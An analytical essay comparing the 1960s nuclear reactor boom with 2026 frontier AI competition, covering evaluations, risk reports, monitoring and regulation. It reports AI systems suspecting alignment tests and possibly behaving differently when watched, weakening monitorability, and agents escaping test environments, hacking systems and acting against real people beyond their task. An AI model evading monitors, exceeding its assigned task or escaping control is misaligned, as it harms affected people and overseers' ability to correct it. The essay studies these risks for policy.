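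Recent sales suggest that buyers use this freedom. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, after new models and price cuts, its growth sped up to almost 50 percent while Anthropic's slowed. New customers could account for some of OpenAI's faster growth. A large company that switches may have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its security checks and retrain its staff. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* adds that Claude may turn up inside software a company already uses, whether or not the company chose it.

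The developers and data center owners are now in the position the utilities once held. They have signed contracts lasting up to 30 years, while their customers can wait before committing.

An AI customer is also less exposed to a misleading price than a utility was. A utility without a guarantee had to pay whatever its plant cost, whereas an AI customer pays a stated price per token and can switch or use less if that price doubles. It still risks needing more tokens than it planned, and Forrester reports that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost of heavy use.

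Paying by the token is like an ordinary construction contract, in which the owner paid for every hour the job took. The analyst in the Morningstar interview expects developers to move toward charging for each completed task. That would be closer to a turnkey contract, because the developer would pay for wasted effort. It would also have the same problem, since a developer paid a fixed fee could save money by using a cheaper model and doing the task less well.

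AI buyers can notice this much more easily than utilities could check a cost estimate. An insurer can give two models 200 old claims and compare their answers with its staff's decisions in an afternoon, for a few dollars. It can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. Jersey Central, by contrast, waited almost six years to see Oyster Creek in commercial operation.

Such tests catch common mistakes but usually miss rare ones. If a model makes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks, a buyer who tries it on 200 has a 98 percent chance of seeing none. To be 95 percent sure of catching at least one, the buyer would need to check about 30,000 answers and recognize the error when it appeared.

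## Whether AI competition outruns safety knowledge in the same way

A buyer's tests often miss rare errors in an AI model, and the AI accidents people fear most would be rarer still, or have never happened. In 1966, reviewers of large reactors similarly had to judge a meltdown that nobody had seen. Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology, but seldom with this part of its history.

### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

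*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first years after the discovery of fission, strategy between rival states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Most of this material is about nuclear weapons. The works on domestic regulation consider nuclear power, but they look at oversight agencies, liability law and accident reporting. None of the works Hatz describes is about how companies sold reactors.

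Some common objections to the analogy apply better to weapons than to reactor sales. Critics point out that governments controlled early nuclear technology while private companies lead in AI, and that people agreed about the nuclear danger after Hiroshima but don't agree about the danger of AI. But private companies also led the reactor boom, and experts disagreed about how dangerous large reactors were. Other objections still hold. AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium, and it changes much faster than nuclear technology.

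Hatz mainly finds that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ a great deal. It can supply concepts, warn of mistakes, or make an ambitious policy easier to imagine. The reactor boom offers at least one concept, design by extrapolation, and one warning, about selling before testing. We can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to go the same way because, as some of the scholars in the review point out, we have only one case and can't rerun history. Evidence that AI is following the same path has to come from AI development itself.

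In one study in the review, Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. They also find that the race is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched. Something like the first effect occurred with reactors, because the AEC valued safety research partly as a way to put larger plants closer to cities.

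### The case that AI is following the same path

In 1966 reactor makers were selling plants much larger than any that experiments had covered. AI developers now produce models whose abilities exceed what existing tests can measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. It could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. In the same month, June 2026, METR also failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own, according to the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*.

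METR has since developed harder tasks. In November it reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). But by then both companies had newer models, just as utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors before LOFT, the AEC's test reactor, was ready.

When tests fall short, developers and evaluators rely partly on experience with earlier models. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly in line with the existing trend, and thought it probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly argues in part that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.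 But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. General Electric's engineers extrapolated from smaller reactors in much the same way, and that experience had not prepared them for the problem of a melted core.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

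METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports resemble the ACRS's August 1966 review of Indian Point 2, which approved the reactor while asking for better emergency cooling. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its risk rating of "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it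 plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The methods for catching a misbehaving model may also be getting weaker. Developers often monitor one AI model with another, which reads the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

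Once reviewers learned that a melted reactor core could breach containment, they could no longer treat emergency cooling and containment as separate defenses. AI developers similarly train models to behave well and use monitoring to catch the cases where training fails. If a more capable model is both harder to train reliably and harder to monitor, those two defenses are not independent either.

### What the companies say about their rivals

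AI companies cite competition when explaining their own decisions. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists actions by Anthropic that he thinks conflict with its stated concern for safety. These include its comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities. The third version dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk.

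Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the comment better but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by showing rivals how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. General Electric faced a similar choice in 1963, when following Karl Cohen's advice to scale up slowly would have left the market to its competitors.

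Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The AEC had a different reason when it kept the ACRS from sending its letter on melted cores in 1966. It feared the public's reaction. METR was at least free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

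Some employees have left in protest. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Three General Electric engineers resigned in a similar protest in 1976, but by then the boom's plants were running or well under construction. Resignations are evidence of what some insiders believe, but insiders who disagree have less reason to speak publicly.

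A wider group of experts shares the concern about competition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6 percent if companies and governments continued as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold. Assuming practical safety measures were in place, the estimate fell to 10 percent or less. These numbers are averages of opinion, but they suggest that the experts thought the danger from competition was partly avoidable.

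### The case that AI is different

Unlike reactor engineers, AI evaluators can test the finished product at full size. Engineers would have had to extrapolate even a perfect result from LOFT to a full-size reactor. An evaluator can give the actual model thousands of tasks, including some designed to provoke misbehavior, and repeat them the next day, and a failed test need not destroy anything.

AI developers also gain experience much faster than reactor operators. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each made ten requests a week, an error that occurred once in a billion requests would appear about twelve times a week. Decades of running American reactors have not been enough to show how rare a large radioactive release is.

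Developers replace their models within months, and they can change a model running on their own computers for every customer at once. Changing a half-built reactor might require its owner to tear out pipes. Institutions have also reacted quickly to some AI incidents. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it was able to resume most of the work. The AEC, by contrast, took seven years after the 1966 warnings to issue its final rule on emergency cooling.

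AI companies have shown some restraint despite competition. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. In defending Anthropic's record, Amodei cites its delay of Mythos, its aggressive filtering of biological requests and its support for a California safety law, all at a cost to the business. General Electric and Westinghouse, by contrast, did not hold back larger reactors to wait for LOFT. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", though he is very worried about future ones.

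### How far experience carries over

The main reply to this case is Hubinger's worry that a good record with today's models may be weak evidence of how stronger ones will behave. A model can behave harmlessly because it has no inclination to cause harm or because it is unable to. Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in every 1,000 chances, but only one attempt in a million succeeds. It will do harm once in a billion chances. If its successor is just as inclined to misbehave but succeeds in one attempt in 100, it will do harm once in 100,000 chances, or 10,000 times as often.

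METR's October review is troubling because, if the risk is low mainly due to the models' limited abilities, it could rise as they improve, even if their inclinations stay the same. Small reactors' size similarly reduced their risk, because their cores gave off less heat after shutdown.

The comparison is not exact, since failed attempts would give a warning that a small reactor did not. With a billion users and good monitoring, a developer might notice thousands of failed attempts before one succeeded. But AISI expects monitoring to become harder, and mistakes can go unnoticed, and so uncorrected, even in simpler safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that for eleven months the company overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse.

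A developer also cannot correct every copy of a model once it releases the weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model without the developer's permission. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people use it. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. In the 1970s the AEC could order changes at every American reactor because it knew where they all were. A reactor is harder to fix than a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but much easier to fix than one with open weights.

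### Who reviews a frontier model

A reactor needed a construction permit, an operating license and a review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a comparable license to train or release a frontier model.

The European Union has the stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can act against a model already on sale, but these powers don't require developers to get approval before selling one. By early December the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, according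 to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

The United States has no federal licensing law for AI. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

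Members of Congress have since proposed much stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had passed by December 4. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines |
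| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some unintended actions by models |

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to Mowshowitz, one of Calvin's complaints is that the bill seems to set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model. Anthropic told The Next Web that it would rewrite part of the bill that overrides state law.

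For now, expert review depends largely on the developers' cooperation. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR may well see more of a company's work than the part-time members of the ACRS saw of General Electric's. But unlike the AEC, which could refuse a permit, METR can only publish its opinion, subject to the redactions it has agreed to.

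Government experts are not closing the gap between AI progress and safety knowledge. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that some risks now arise while a model is still in development. But AISI plans to develop best practice with companies and does not seek to impose requirements.

AI reviewers also lack an agreed standard for acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that nuclear engineers developed ways to measure risk but left it to society to decide how much was acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of these methods, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life. AI has no such limit, so developers choose their own. In 1965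 and 1966, however, the ACRS was still describing nuclear accidents as "very unlikely" without giving a number. Later nuclear regulation is therefore a better model for setting AI risk limits than the reviews that approved the boom's reactors.

### Whether the reactor record favors licensing

The AEC had the power to stop a reactor, but it approved Indian Point 2 in the same week that its advisers asked for basic research on melted fuel. A license can even do harm if experts have postponed a question and buyers take the license as proof that it is settled.

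Still, licensing gave reviewers, including the ACRS, the leverage to get better emergency cooling at Dresden 2 and 3 and later to make owners run some reactors at lower power. METR lacks that leverage because it has no license to withhold.

The reactor record therefore supports making licenses depend on specific evidence. The AEC could have capped the size of reactors until it had results from LOFT. Similarly, a regulator could forbid training runs above a certain size until developers passed agreed tests for misalignment. The rule would apply to every developer in the country, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. But it would require tests that work, and Cotra argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If the tests are poor, the regulator must either block everything or approve models on weak evidence, as the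 AEC did with reactors.

Timing is another difficulty. The AEC took more than three years, on average, to decide on permit applications filed in 1970. AI developers replace their models faster than that, so a review that long could easily finish after the model was obsolete. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which corresponds to a reactor's operating license. By then the developer has paid for training and may have been using the model internally for months. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would work inside the companies, so they could see problems earlier.

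The AEC also wanted the industry to grow, and AI regulators may have divided loyalties too. In 1955 one of its commissioners feared that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. Seventy years later Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a remark Abiri quotes. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, has committed to making Europe a global leader in AI. The American proposals would put the regulator in a department whose main job is to promote business.

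Vance's concern is partly about foreign competition, which mostly was not an issue in reactor licensing. An American limit on AI training would not bind Chinese developers. Abiri replies that an advantage gained by deregulating would not last, since the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. But the narrow gap could also be an argument against pausing, because a close rival could take the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the United States has more room to slow down than its politicians suggest.

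### What would settle the disagreement

The answer depends largely on whether risk grows with scale in ways that do not show up in smaller systems. It did for reactors, for physical reasons that engineers could have worked out in advance. AI has no comparable theory, but developers could test how well they extrapolate. Before training a larger model, they could use smaller models to predict how often it will deceive its users or evade its monitors, and give the predictions to an outside evaluator. If the predictions held for several generations, in tests that the models did not recognize as tests, developers would have more reason to rely on experience with weaker models. A single large, unexpected jump in either behavior would be a strong reason to stop relying on that experience.

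People also disagree about whether safety research lags because of competition or because companies give it too little priority. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats race dynamics and corporate indifference as separate causes that make other risks worse. The distinction matters because safety research can lag without competition. LOFT's early delays came mostly from weak direction inside the AEC, which had no rival.

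The evidence for AI is ambiguous. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading developers consistently report results on tests of ability but leave most safety tests blank. They may be saving time because of competition, but they may also care too little about safety or distrust the tests. Comparing how a developer behaves when it is well ahead and when a rival is close would help show whether competition is the cause. If the developer uses a lead to test for longer, competition is probably the constraint, and a rule that slows everyone equally would help. If it releases models just as quickly, such a rule would only give the developer time that it might not use for safety.

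The companies already hold much of the evidence needed for this comparison. Their records would show when each safety test finished, when managers decided to release the model, how much computing power the safety teams received and whether any result caused a delay. A regulator could collect these records in confidence and publish the findings without the technical details that would help a competitor.
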